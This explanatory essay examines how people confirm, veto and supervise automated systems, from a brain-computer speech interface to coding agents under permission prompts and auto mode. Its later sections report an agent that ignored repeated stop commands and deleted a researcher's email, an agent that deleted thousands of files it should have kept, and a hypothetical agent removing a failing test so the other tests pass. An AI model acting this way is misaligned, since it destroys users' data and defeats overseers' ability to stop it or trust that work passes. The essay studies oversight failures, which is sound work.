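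These figures don't show what share of the errors T15 caught, because only he knew what he had meant to say. If he overlooked a wrong word and marked the sentence "correct", it counts as correct in the study. He had good reason to be careful, since the system used the sentences he approved to retrain the decoder. He estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time, but that covers only accidental selections with his gaze. He could not have estimated how many errors he failed to notice.

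### How he corrects a sentence

In the earliest version of the interface, T15 had to repeat the whole sentence if any word was wrong, which Peracha and colleagues say proved impractical. Repeating an average sentence takes only 11.5 seconds, but words the decoder got wrong the first time, such as an unusual name, are likely to come out wrong again, and each attempt takes effort for someone with ALS.

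The researchers replaced repetition with correction screens, which went through three versions. In the first, T15 chose from the five sentences that the decoder ranked most likely. The second added a separate screen where he could replace individual words. The latest puts both on one screen and lets him add or delete words, request new suggestions, or spell out a replacement on an on-screen keyboard.

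Peracha and colleagues illustrate the process with the output "Hello how did you?" The user first sees alternative versions of the whole sentence. If none is right, he selects "did", and a language model suggests words that would fit in its place, including "are". He chooses "are" and returns to the rating screen to approve "Hello how are you?"

With each version, T15 spent longer on corrections and, in the end, completed more of them:

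| Version | Average time per sentence | Sentences he then marked fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 19 seconds | 40% |
| Sentences and words on separate screens | 34 seconds | 41% |
| Sentences and words on one screen, with more editing tools | 62 seconds | 59% |

Peracha and colleagues take this as a sign that he found the newest screens worthwhile and put accuracy before speed. That is plausible, because nothing forced him to stay on the screen for a minute. However, they introduced the versions one after another while the decoder and T15's habits were also changing, so the design may not account for the whole difference. As the decoder improved, the errors that remained may have been harder to fix. The time spent per fully corrected sentence (average time divided by success rate) also rose, from about 48 seconds in the first version to about 105 seconds in the latest.

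With the latest screens, T15 took about a minute to correct a sentence, a long time for such a small repair. According to Card and colleagues, the sentences he corrected successfully averaged 10.5 words, of which he changed 1.33. He could say the whole sentence in about 11 seconds, so fixing one or two words took him more than five times as long as saying all of them.

Choosing a whole alternative sentence took him 18 seconds on average, compared with 46 seconds for editing word by word. Yet he edited word by word for 91.2% of the sentences he successfully corrected. Part of the time difference arises because the sentences he replaced whole were shorter, averaging 9 words compared with 18 for those he edited. (These lengths are hard to reconcile with the average of 10.5 words in the other paper, and the two may cover different periods.) Peracha and colleagues conclude that the alternative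 sentences often did not include the one he wanted.

T15 had the most success correcting sentences by typing, the method that relied least on the language model. When he typed a replacement himself, he ended up with a fully correct sentence 76% of the time, compared with 65% when he added words, deleted them or asked for new suggestions. He may have reserved typing for sentences with a single persistent error, which would exaggerate its benefit. Still, typing lets him enter a surname that the model has never seen, for which suggestions are of little use.

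The 12.9% in the outcomes table understates how often T15 tried to correct something, because it covers only the sentences he got entirely right. At a success rate of 59%, he would have had to open the correction screen for about 22% of all sentences to complete that many. If each attempt took 62 seconds and each review took three seconds, his effective rate would be about 23 words per minute, instead of the 29 in the earlier illustration. This is only a rough guide, because it applies the latest version's figures to the whole period. T15 himself estimated that he gets a sentence entirely right in 30% to 40% of attempts, which would mean even more attempts.

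### When he decides it is worth the trouble

T15 decides whether to correct a sentence by how much work the correction would take. In written answers to Card and colleagues, he explained that if a sentence has a single mistake, he normally checks whether he can make it fully correct. If it is "completely hot garbage", he marks it incorrect and moves on. He can often tell at a glance, because the worst outputs are plainly the wrong length for what he tried to say.

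He also says that he has checked every time since the researchers told him how important it was, so the habit may not have come naturally. His ratings and corrections supply training data for the decoder, so time spent on one sentence benefits both later sentences and the study. Someone who bought the device and wasn't taking part in a study might correct much less. The 12.9% therefore reflects the habits of a committed research participant as well as the usefulness of the screens.

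He turns the rating step off altogether three or four times a week, either because he has moved his chair out of range of the eye tracker or because he needs to talk very quickly in an emergency. He estimates that this affects less than 1% of his sentences. Dropping the check makes sense in an emergency because each second of delay does more harm, although a wrong word could also do more harm then. Whether the check is worth the delay depends on both risks, and T15's interface lets him decide.

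### Speaking faster with more errors

T15 also trades speed against accuracy in the way he speaks. At first he tried to speak aloud and produced some sound. Over time he switched to mouthing words silently, which he finds less tiring, and his speed in everyday use rose from about 30 to more than 50 words per minute. Card and colleagues compared the two techniques in sessions where he repeated sentences from a screen. The decoder got more than 99% of words right at 30.6 words per minute when he vocalised, and 96.5% right at 49.7 words per minute when he spoke silently. They suspect that he moves his mouth and tongue more strongly and precisely when he vocalises, which may produce a clearer signal.

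Which technique is better depends on how the user handles errors. The table below applies the formula to sentences of 10.7 words, assuming that each review takes three seconds, each correction takes 62 seconds, and errors occur independently from word to word.

| | Vocalised | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate (words per minute) | 30.6 | 49.7 |
| Words decoded correctly | 99% | 96.5% |
| Sentences with at least one error | 10% | 32% |
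| Effective rate if he leaves the errors | 27 | 40 |
| Effective rate if he corrects every faulty sentence | 21 | 18 |

Silent speech is much faster for T15 if he lets small errors pass, but vocalising is slightly faster if he insists on perfect text, because he saves more time on corrections than he loses while speaking. When he insists on perfect text, the two methods take the same time at about 37 seconds per correction, so silent speech would be faster in both cases if the correction screen let him fix errors more quickly than that.

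This speed comparison leaves out fatigue, which matters a great deal to someone who uses the device for nine hours a day. T15 chose silent speech because it takes less effort, and Card and colleagues add that the correction screens make its lower accuracy acceptable. Being able to correct errors therefore lets him use a technique that is faster and easier but produces more of them.

### What one participant cannot show

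The home study shows that one person could use a speech BCI for most of his waking life, with a check after almost every sentence, and still want to keep using it. It cannot show how common that would be. T15 has reliable control of his gaze, a signal that has remained stable for almost two years, a job that involves a lot of writing, and a team of engineers who adapted the interface to his requests. Someone whose eye movements are failing would take longer to make each selection. The system also lets users move a cursor with brain activity, but T15 preferred gaze for these screens, so his experience provides little evidence of how much time and effort approval would take without it.

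The researchers also did not compare T15's conversations with and without the confirmation step, so they cannot say how much it slowed him down or how many misunderstandings it prevented. They could test this with a single participant by switching the step on and off in random order and asking his conversation partners what they had understood. They would need more participants to learn how much the effects vary from person to person.

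### What it costs to read a suggestion

A suggested word on a phone keyboard is a small confirmation step, because the typist has to notice it, compare it with the intended word, and accept or ignore it. In *A Cost-Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, Quinn and Zhai (2016) asked people to copy text on a keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when they were likely enough to be useful. When suggestions appeared more readily, people pressed fewer keys and liked the keyboard better, but they took longer on average to enter the text because they spent more time looking at suggestions than they saved on typing.

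Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, a study of more than 37,000 volunteers who copied sentences on their own phones. People who used autocorrection tended to type faster than others, and people who used word suggestions tended to type more slowly. Autocorrection changes a word without confirmation, so the typist attends to it only when something looks wrong. However, the study did not assign people to either feature, so slow typists may simply be more inclined to use suggestions. Quinn and Zhai's experiment is better evidence that the suggestions themselves take time.

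Whether a suggestion saves time depends on how long it takes to type a letter. Suppose that looking at a suggestion takes one second, that it is right half the time, and that accepting it replaces four keystrokes with one. The typist then saves an average of one and a half keystrokes per look. At 36 words per minute, with the usual convention of five characters per word, a keystroke takes a third of a second, so a one-second look saves only half a second of typing. T15 typed at 6.3 words per minute with his head-controlled mouse, which is almost two seconds per keystroke, so the same look would save him nearly three seconds of typing on average.

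That difference makes language models much more attractive in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), the tools for people who cannot rely on natural speech. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024) tested a system called SpeakFaster in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users with ALS*. The user types little more than the first letter of each word, and a language model proposes full phrases that fit. "I w t g o" might produce "I want to go out". If no proposal is right, the user can spell out some of the words to narrow the choice.

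In simulations, SpeakFaster saved 57% more physical actions than a conventional predictive keyboard. When 19 people who did not use AAC tried it on a phone, they saved a similar proportion of keystrokes, but their typing speed changed relatively little. Two people with ALS who typed with their eyes entered text 29% to 60% faster than before. Two users are too few to estimate the gain reliably, but the contrast is what one would expect if reading proposals takes everyone some time and only slow typists save enough time on keystrokes to make up for it.

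In *"The less I type, the better"* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 AAC users tried phrases from a language model for extending a short reply, answering questions about themselves, and asking for help. They thought the phrases could save them time and effort, but they also wanted the wording to reflect their own style and preferences.

Reviewing a suggestion takes more work when users want it to match their own style as well as be accurate. A user checking only for accuracy can approve "I would appreciate some assistance" as a request for help, but one who also wants to sound like themselves may have to reject it, look through several alternatives or edit the wording, which takes time the suggestion was supposed to save. If the model learned the user's style, the user could accept more of its phrases at first reading. Otherwise, someone in a hurry may accept a sentence that is accurate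 but doesn't sound like them.

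## How faster automation shortens the time to intervene

Unlike T15's interface, many systems don't wait for approval. The user of such a system can prevent an error only if this condition holds:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ intervention window

To intervene, a user has to notice that something looks or sounds wrong, work out what the system is doing and whether to stop it, and then act. Acting includes the user's own movement and the delay before the system responds. This last step can take the longest if the only working off switch is in another room.

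Suppose an agent displays a command that deletes the "scratch" folder and runs it four seconds later. The developer glances at the screen after one second, takes two more to remember the notes in that folder, and presses a key to cancel half a second after that. This takes 3.5 seconds in total, so the notes survive. If the agent ran twice as fast, the developer would have only two seconds and would lose the notes despite reacting just as quickly.

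Faster automation can also increase the time people need to respond. People who are watching several fast systems, or who have stopped following one closely, take longer to notice and understand an error.

### A voice that keeps up with the speaker

Like T15's home interface, the speech BCI in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* showed the words before voicing them. If the third word of a ten-word sentence is wrong and the user speaks at 56 words per minute, the remaining seven words take 7.5 seconds, so the user has at least that long to spot the mistake before the voice starts.

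Streaming speech synthesis, which T15 hopes to use, removes this interval by producing sound while the user is still attempting the sentence. Two teams published such systems in 2025. Littlejohn and colleagues built the first for a woman called Ann, who cannot vocalise at all, according to Ellery's announcement for the University of California. Their previous system took about eight seconds to produce a sentence. The new one produces its first sound within a second of the brain signal that marks the start of an attempt, and continues until she stops. According to ScienceAlert, it processes the signal in steps of 80 milliseconds. The researchers report that it was as accurate as the slower version and could produce 26 rare words they had left out of its training.

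Wairagkar and colleagues tested a device that turns brain signals into speech with a man who has ALS. UC Davis' *First-of-its-kind technology helps man with ALS 'speak' in real time* gives the delay between brain signal and sound as 25 milliseconds, about how long people normally wait to hear their own voice. Listeners understood almost 60% of his words with the device, compared with 4% without it.

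Making both systems faster gave their users more guidance control, which Maslen and Rainey wanted for speech. The man in the UC Davis study could raise his pitch to turn a sentence into a question, stress a particular word, and interject. Sergey Stavisky, the study's senior author, adds that users of such a system can interrupt others and are less likely to be interrupted by accident. Ann told the researchers that she felt more in control with streaming than with the earlier text-to-speech method.

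Without a draft, however, the user can first notice a decoder error when the loudspeaker produces it. The listener hears it at the same moment, so the intervention window for that word is zero. The delay before the sound doesn't help, because the user can't object to a word that the system has decoded but not yet shown. Ann's system would have a usable window of up to a second only if it displayed each word before voicing it.

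The user may not notice some errors. If listeners miss four words in ten, some of those words probably sound almost right but are too unclear for a stranger. The speaker, who knows the intended words, may well hear them as correct.

### How quickly people can stop

A veto can still prevent the rest of a sentence, and the faster a person can stop, the more of it they prevent. Psychologists measure stopping speed with the stop-signal task. In *The effects of impulsivity and proactive inhibition on reactive inhibition*, Castro-Meneses, Johnson and Sowman (2015) gave the task to 44 healthy adults aged 18 to 29. When a coloured circle appeared, participants responded as fast as they could, either by pressing a button or by saying the vowel in "hit". On some trials the circle was yellow, which meant that a purple one might follow. If it did, they had to withhold the response.

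A successful stop produces no response to time, so the researchers have to infer how long stopping took. They treat the task as a race between going and stopping, where the process that finishes first determines whether the person responds. The program showed the stop signal, a purple circle, 30 milliseconds later after each success and 30 milliseconds earlier after each failure, until people failed about half the time. At that point each process finishes first about half the time, so the stop must finish at about the person's median response time. For example, if the median response takes 430 milliseconds and the purple circle appears after 200, the stopping time is 230 milliseconds.

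Castro-Meneses and colleagues found average stopping times of 230 milliseconds for the voice and 213 for the hand. In *Stop signals delay synchrony more for finger tapping than vocalization*, where people kept to a rhythm, the averages were 188 milliseconds for vocalising and 153 for tapping. A fifth of a second is a reasonable round figure for stopping under good conditions.

Stopping is harder in conversation. The volunteers had an unmistakable signal and only had to hold back a single vowel or button press, whereas a BCI user has to judge whether the word just produced is right, and most words will be. Castro-Meneses and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people took longer to stop when there were two possible signals and they had to ignore one of them, which is closer to what a veto requires. Their own volunteers prepared more when stop signals were more likely, and more preparation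 was associated with faster stopping. But the researchers measured preparation by how much people slowed their ordinary responses, so a user who is always ready to veto may speak more slowly.

Results from healthy volunteers may not carry over to people with speech impairments either. *An fMRI study of initiation and inhibition of manual and spoken responses* reports that some studies found adults who stutter took longer to stop than other people, but another found no difference.

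Natural speakers sometimes interrupt themselves less than 200 milliseconds after starting a wrong word, according to *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, which calls this delay the "error-to-cutoff interval". *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* gives delays as short as 100 to 150 milliseconds, too short for the speakers to have heard the mistake, so they must have caught it internally, before or while they said it. In an experiment by Lackner and Tuller, people whose own voices were masked by noise still detected their errors, and faster than people who could hear themselves.

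This internal check would probably help a BCI user who picks the wrong word, because the mistake is in the user's own speech plan. It cannot help when the decoder produces a different word from the one the user planned, because that error occurs after the signal has left the brain. The user can notice it only by listening, which is slower.

The table estimates how many more words a listener hears after the user recognises an error. The first row uses the laboratory stopping time. The second uses the half-second to one second that T15 needs to select a button with his gaze, not counting the time he takes to find it. The third assumes the user stops trying to speak, but the voice runs a second behind and finishes saying what the system has already decoded.

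| How the user stops the voice | Time until silence | Extra words at 56 words per minute | Extra words at 150 words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop command | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gaze button | 0.5 to 1 second | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| Stops attempting speech | 1.2 seconds | 1.1 | 3 |

The veto should therefore cut the sound directly instead of waiting for the decoder to run out of speech. But even an instant veto comes after the wrong word. If a patient wants an operation postponed and the device's last word is "cancelled", there is nothing left to stop. If the device drops "not" from "do not call him today", the user can't detect the omission until the listener has heard "do call", and stopping the speech there still leaves an instruction to call.

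The user then has to correct the sentence aloud by adding a phrase, as Sankaran and colleagues foresee. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues take their warning to mean that the faulty output may coincide with the user's next sentence, which the user must either abandon or finish while the listener is still acting on the error.

The extra phrase also has to pass through the same decoder. "No, I said postponed" takes a little over four seconds at 56 words per minute. If listeners had an independent 60% chance of understanding each word, they would catch all four only 13% of the time. Context would improve those odds considerably, since a listener who has just heard "no" expects a correction. Still, at this level of intelligibility, a spoken correction is much less dependable than a draft on a screen. Streaming will be suitable for casual conversation long before it is suitable for consenting to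 an operation.

### More actions than one person can check

With a speech BCI, the user at least hears every word. A developer with several agents may not see most of what they do. If each action takes the same time to review, the share that one person can check is

coverage = 60 ÷ (number of agents × actions per minute × seconds per review)

up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose four agents each take six actions a minute, and the developer needs 10 seconds to review an action. The agents then generate 240 seconds of review every minute. The developer has 60, so at most a quarter of the actions can get a review, even if the developer does nothing else.

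If the agents have to wait for approval, the developer can check every action but can approve only six a minute in total. Two agents taking turns could reach that limit, since one can prepare an action while the developer reviews the other's, so the third and fourth agents would not increase the number of actions approved.

If the agents don't wait, the backlog grows by 18 actions a minute. After ten minutes, a developer who reads the actions in order will be reviewing what the agents did two and a half minutes into the run. Those actions took effect seven and a half minutes ago, so it is too late to prevent them. The developer could keep up by skipping three out of every four actions, but would then catch at most a quarter of the harmful ones, unless something flags them for review.

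To check all 24 actions a minute, the developer would have to spend 2.5 seconds on each. That may be enough for a command that lists files, but probably not for one that changes a database. (Whether people actually read what they approve is a separate problem.)

The rates in this calculation are assumptions, but running several agents at once is common. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product site, quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually has three or four Claude Code sessions open and checks on them when he needs to. Vorwerck writes that human review becomes "the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. In auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Anthropic, which sells the product, presents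 this as an advantage, and it is one for users who find the interruptions tedious. But each interruption also gave users a chance to check the work. An agent that used to pause every two minutes would now pause every 18, after 108 actions at the rate assumed above.

Zhou also describes an agent that he ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. It produced three pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone can inspect before adding them to the shared code. At six actions a minute, a seven-hour run contains 2,520 actions, and reading them all at 10 seconds each would take another seven hours. A developer will sensibly read the three pull requests instead, and can still catch errors in the code before it is added to the shared version. But this review doesn't cover actions that took effect immediately, such as sending a message or deleting a file outside the project.

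Counting actions can also make a run look easier to supervise than it is, because one command may have thousands of effects. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a developer's account of a coding agent that was clearing out a test environment containing 614 apparent folders that pointed to the developer's working files. The agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, some 48,000 of which it should have kept. At that rate, at least 4,600 files would disappear during a ten-second review. The story comes from a single Reddit post that no longer exists, so it's weak evidence that the incident happened as described. The speed is not unusual, though, since any script that deletes files in a loop can work faster than a person can react. The only useful time to review such a script is before it starts.

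### When the user has to catch up first

Ten seconds is a fair guess for a developer who already knows what the agent is doing. Someone who has been away from the screen needs more time to judge the deletion of "scratch", because the command doesn't show whether the agent created that folder, what it now contains, or whether an earlier step copied the contents somewhere else.

Human-factors researchers use the term *situation awareness* for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People doing a task build this awareness as they go, because each step depends on the last. A person who only supervises can lose it without noticing, because nothing goes wrong while the automation works. Losing it this way is usually called being "out of the loop".

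In automated driving, a driver may be reading when the car asks them to take over because of roadworks ahead. The driver then has to put the book down, look up, find the other vehicles and judge their speed before choosing whether to brake or change lane. *Take-over time* is the time from the car's request until the driver has control again. A driver can have both hands on the wheel well before knowing where to steer, so a measurement that ends when the hands reach the wheel will underestimate how long a safe take-over needs.

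For agents, catching up reduces the coverage calculated above. Suppose that a developer needs 20 seconds to get back into an agent's work each time they switch to it, and then 10 seconds for each action. With four agents running at six actions a minute, the developer can switch often or stay with one agent for longer:

| Actions reviewed before switching | Share of all actions checked | Time each agent then runs unwatched |
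|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.5 minutes |
| 5 | 18% | 3.5 minutes |
| 20 | 23% | 11 minutes |

Staying longer with each agent reduces the time lost to catching up, though no schedule gets the developer back to 25%. Longer stays also leave the other three agents unwatched for longer. The 20 seconds needed to catch up would probably grow with the absence, since an agent takes 66 more actions in 11 unwatched minutes.

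A longer window between an error and the harm it causes doesn't guarantee that the user can intervene. An agent working overnight might wrongly decide that a failing test is out of date and remove it at 10:20 p.m. The developer would have until the next morning to prevent any harm to the shared code, a window of more than ten hours. But by then the remaining tests would all pass, and hundreds of later steps would depend on the decision. Someone who saw the removal as it happened might have objected in seconds, whereas in the morning the developer would have to suspect that a test was missing before they could look for the reason.

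A supervisor can save time by stopping the system first and understanding the problem later. Pausing a coding agent usually does little harm, because it can resume from the same point. The developer then only has to notice the problem and pause the agent in time, and can take an hour to work out what went wrong. The driver in the example can't do this, because stopping in a motorway lane may be more dangerous than the roadworks. Take-over times measured in cars therefore probably make intervention look harder than it is for agents that are safe to pause. Speech can also be paused, but this is awkward, and the listener may think the sentence has ended.

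Pausing first works only if the user notices that something is wrong, and people who aren't following the work are the least likely to notice. It also requires a stop command that works immediately and from wherever the user is.

### The agent that deleted a researcher's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue noticed a problem with her AI agent in time to intervene but could not stop it. Yue is a director at Meta who works on AI safety and alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email and other accounts. It ran on a Mac mini, and she was sending it instructions from her phone.

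In posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the researcher said she had tried the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox, where it behaved well. She then asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her real inbox, and told it not to act until she said so. She meant this as a confirmation step, but it was only an instruction in the conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it.

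The real inbox was much bigger. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, and the emails counted towards that limit along with Yue's instructions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, an agent that reaches the limit compresses the earlier material into a shorter version, a step called compaction, and loses detail. Yue says this is how the agent lost her instruction to wait, though it kept the task of clearing out the inbox.

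Futurism's *Safety Last* describes Yue's screenshots of what followed. The agent announced that it would trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue told it not to do that, and then to stop and do nothing. It carried on, planning to keep looping until all the old email was gone. She wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" in capitals, which didn't work either. She then ran to the Mac mini and shut down every process the agent was running. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

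Yue saw the agent's messages stating its plan and understood at once that it was ignoring her instruction. Almost all of the delay came from trying to stop it. Her messages reached the conversation but did not halt the deletions, and the control that worked was on another machine, a Mac mini she had to run to. On a slower system, she might have lost only a few emails in the time it took to reach it.

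The incident attracted much attention, partly because of Yue's job. Fortune (2026) reported close to 10 million views of her original post, and Krebs on Security (2026) also covered it. All of these accounts rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots, so they don't independently confirm each detail. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) raises the possibility that none of it was real, and calls it odd that she never tried the word "stop" by itself. However, she described the episode under her own name, called it a "rookie mistake", and gained little from it professionally. Her explanation also fits how such agents handle long conversations.

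Other users told Yue that OpenClaw aborts the current task when it receives a message consisting only of "stop", and that she would have had to repeat the message if several tasks were waiting. If they are right, she could have used her phone to end the deletions in a second or two. Her longer messages apparently went to the model as more text to interpret while it was in the middle of a job. A person watching their email disappear is likely to type whatever comes to mind, so a stop command that requires one exact form will not work for some of the people who need it.

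## Why an approval is not always a review

A permission prompt removes the time pressure because the agent waits for as long as the developer needs to notice the word "scratch" and refuse the deletion. But approving takes one keystroke whether or not the developer has read the command, so a log of approvals doesn't show how much the developer checked.

The detection rate does:

detection rate = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests

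Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful, and the developer approves 970 and refuses 30. The approval rate is 97% whether the refusals include one harmful request or all five, but the detection rate is 20% in the first case and 100% in the second.

### What a high approval rate can hide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. In August 2026, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Neither article explains how Anthropic calculated the rate, so the increase may not reflect a change in behaviour.

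Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, although it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users could approve 97% of requests and catch every harmful one or hardly any. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refuses every harmful request and no others will approve 99.9%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of single actions, which shows that they are willing to refuse. But some of the gap reflects how much there is to object to rather than how carefully people look. A developer might send back a plan to tidy up a project just because it includes a library update they would rather do later, while a command that lists the files in a folder gives them nothing to disagree with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software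 practitioners and a survey of another 115, recommends that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. This would make refusals easier to interpret.

The ways people avoid prompts are better evidence of *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention that follows many routine approvals. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python command allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

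*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set actions to run without a prompt, for example by turning on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything. Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

In 31 of the reports, the prompt did not tell the user enough. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. A developer could read the whole prompt and still not know what would happen. A review can therefore fail through fatigue, when the person isn't paying attention, or because the prompt leaves out what they need to know.

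### One dangerous command per session

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing which requests are harmful, so Anthropic planted a harmful one. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

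Only 143 testers refused, a detection rate of 13.6%. Each tester made one such decision, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 12% to 16%. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers refused six that it allowed. The other two figures in the table follow by subtraction.

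| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, the number stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943. The testers refused 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, perhaps because the commands it missed also looked harmless to them. If two reviewers tend to miss the same things, using both adds less protection than their separate detection rates suggest.

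Anthropic has an interest in this result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the planted commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was or how much a tester needed to know to recognise it.

The testers' detection rate was probably lower because they were working in an environment built for the study, where their own files were not at risk. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes the same problem in laboratory studies of browser warnings. In one, 53% of participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of those who used their own password instead of playing a role. In another, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Developers working on their own projects may well catch more than 13.6% of obviously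 dangerous commands, although the testers' results cannot show how many more.

The choice of commands, by contrast, probably made the dangerous ones easier to catch. The testers missed commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, and they would presumably have done worse with one that is dangerous only in context, such as the deletion of "scratch".

Testers' detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic does not report how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. People who approve quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

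Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains only part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on. They may have brought habits from earlier work with similar tools, trusted the agent, or failed to understand the command. Giving developers fewer prompts might keep the share who reject the command nearer to 17% than 5%, but even at 17%, review is a poor safeguard because it misses about five out of six dangerous commands.

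### How people get used to warnings

*Habituation* is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. For example, people stop noticing the hum of a refrigerator. Computer security researchers have found a similar effect with warnings.

Akhawe and Felt recorded how people who had agreed to share their data responded to 25.4 million warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox during 2013. The warnings covered sites that install harmful software (malware), sites that trick visitors into giving away passwords (phishing), and sites whose identity the browser could not verify (SSL warnings). The table gives the percentage of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

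| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of the six rates are low enough to contradict the idea that people ignore every warning. The rates also roughly reflect how often each kind of warning was right. Almost all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas an SSL warning often meant only that a website was badly set up. Earlier research had found such false alarms on 20% of the thousand most popular sites that used SSL. Clicking through may therefore have been reasonable for many SSL warnings, much as approving is for most permission prompts.

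The evidence for habituation comes from differences among Chrome's SSL warnings. The most common warning, shown when the browser did not recognise the authority vouching for the site, made up 56% of the total, and people clicked through it 82% of the time. Warnings about expired certificates made up about 18%, and people clicked through them 57% of the time. Of those who clicked through, about half did so within 1.7 seconds for the common warning and 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue. They also mention a simpler explanation that would fit the data, which is that a newly expired certificate is a surprise on a familiar site, whereas an unrecognised authority triggers the same warning on every visit.

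Two of their other findings bear on the design of permission prompts. Extra clicks did little to make people reconsider. In Firefox, bypassing an SSL warning took three clicks, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. People opened Chrome's explanation of the problem for only 1.6% of SSL warnings, so any detail that should affect the decision needs to be in the prompt itself.

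Brain imaging shows that people begin to habituate to a warning by the second time they see it. Using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply on the second viewing and fell further with each repetition. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) found that warnings produced more activity than neutral images in some brain regions, but the response to both declined to a similar extent.

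Some of the same researchers followed the effect over five consecutive days. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people each day while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each person saw 20 warnings that never changed and 20 whose appearance varied, each four times a day. Their eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the five days.

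Looking less at a familiar image doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked apps from an Android app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They had also tested the students to make sure they knew the list.

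At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55%. Those whose warnings changed in appearance, for instance through a different colour, a symbol or an animation, still refused 76%. Varying the design therefore reduced the decline from 32 percentage points to 11.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, about a third of them risky, and knew exactly what to look for. A developer may see more prompts than that in a few minutes, hardly any of them harmful, and has no list of forbidden commands to compare them with. Developers are likely to habituate faster under those conditions, but the tasks differ, so this comparison cannot show how much faster.

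Changing a permission prompt's appearance should therefore help only by getting people to pay attention. A red background may get a developer to read the command that deletes "scratch", but the developer may still not know what is in the folder. The effect may also wear off. The students' performance declined even with varied warnings, and the experiment lasted only three weeks.

### Other measurements of how people review agents

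Independent researchers have found much higher detection rates than Anthropic did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) analysed results from 113 people who did not work in software and who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them. A group of 34 people who had to approve or refuse every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching actions.

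Approval rates varied widely around that average. Of those 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport unasked to confirm a flight, 12 let it read private messages, and only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Someone who approved the phone call may have read the request and decided it was helpful. Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, so the 40% that went through includes choices participants might defend, unlike the approvals in Anthropic's study.

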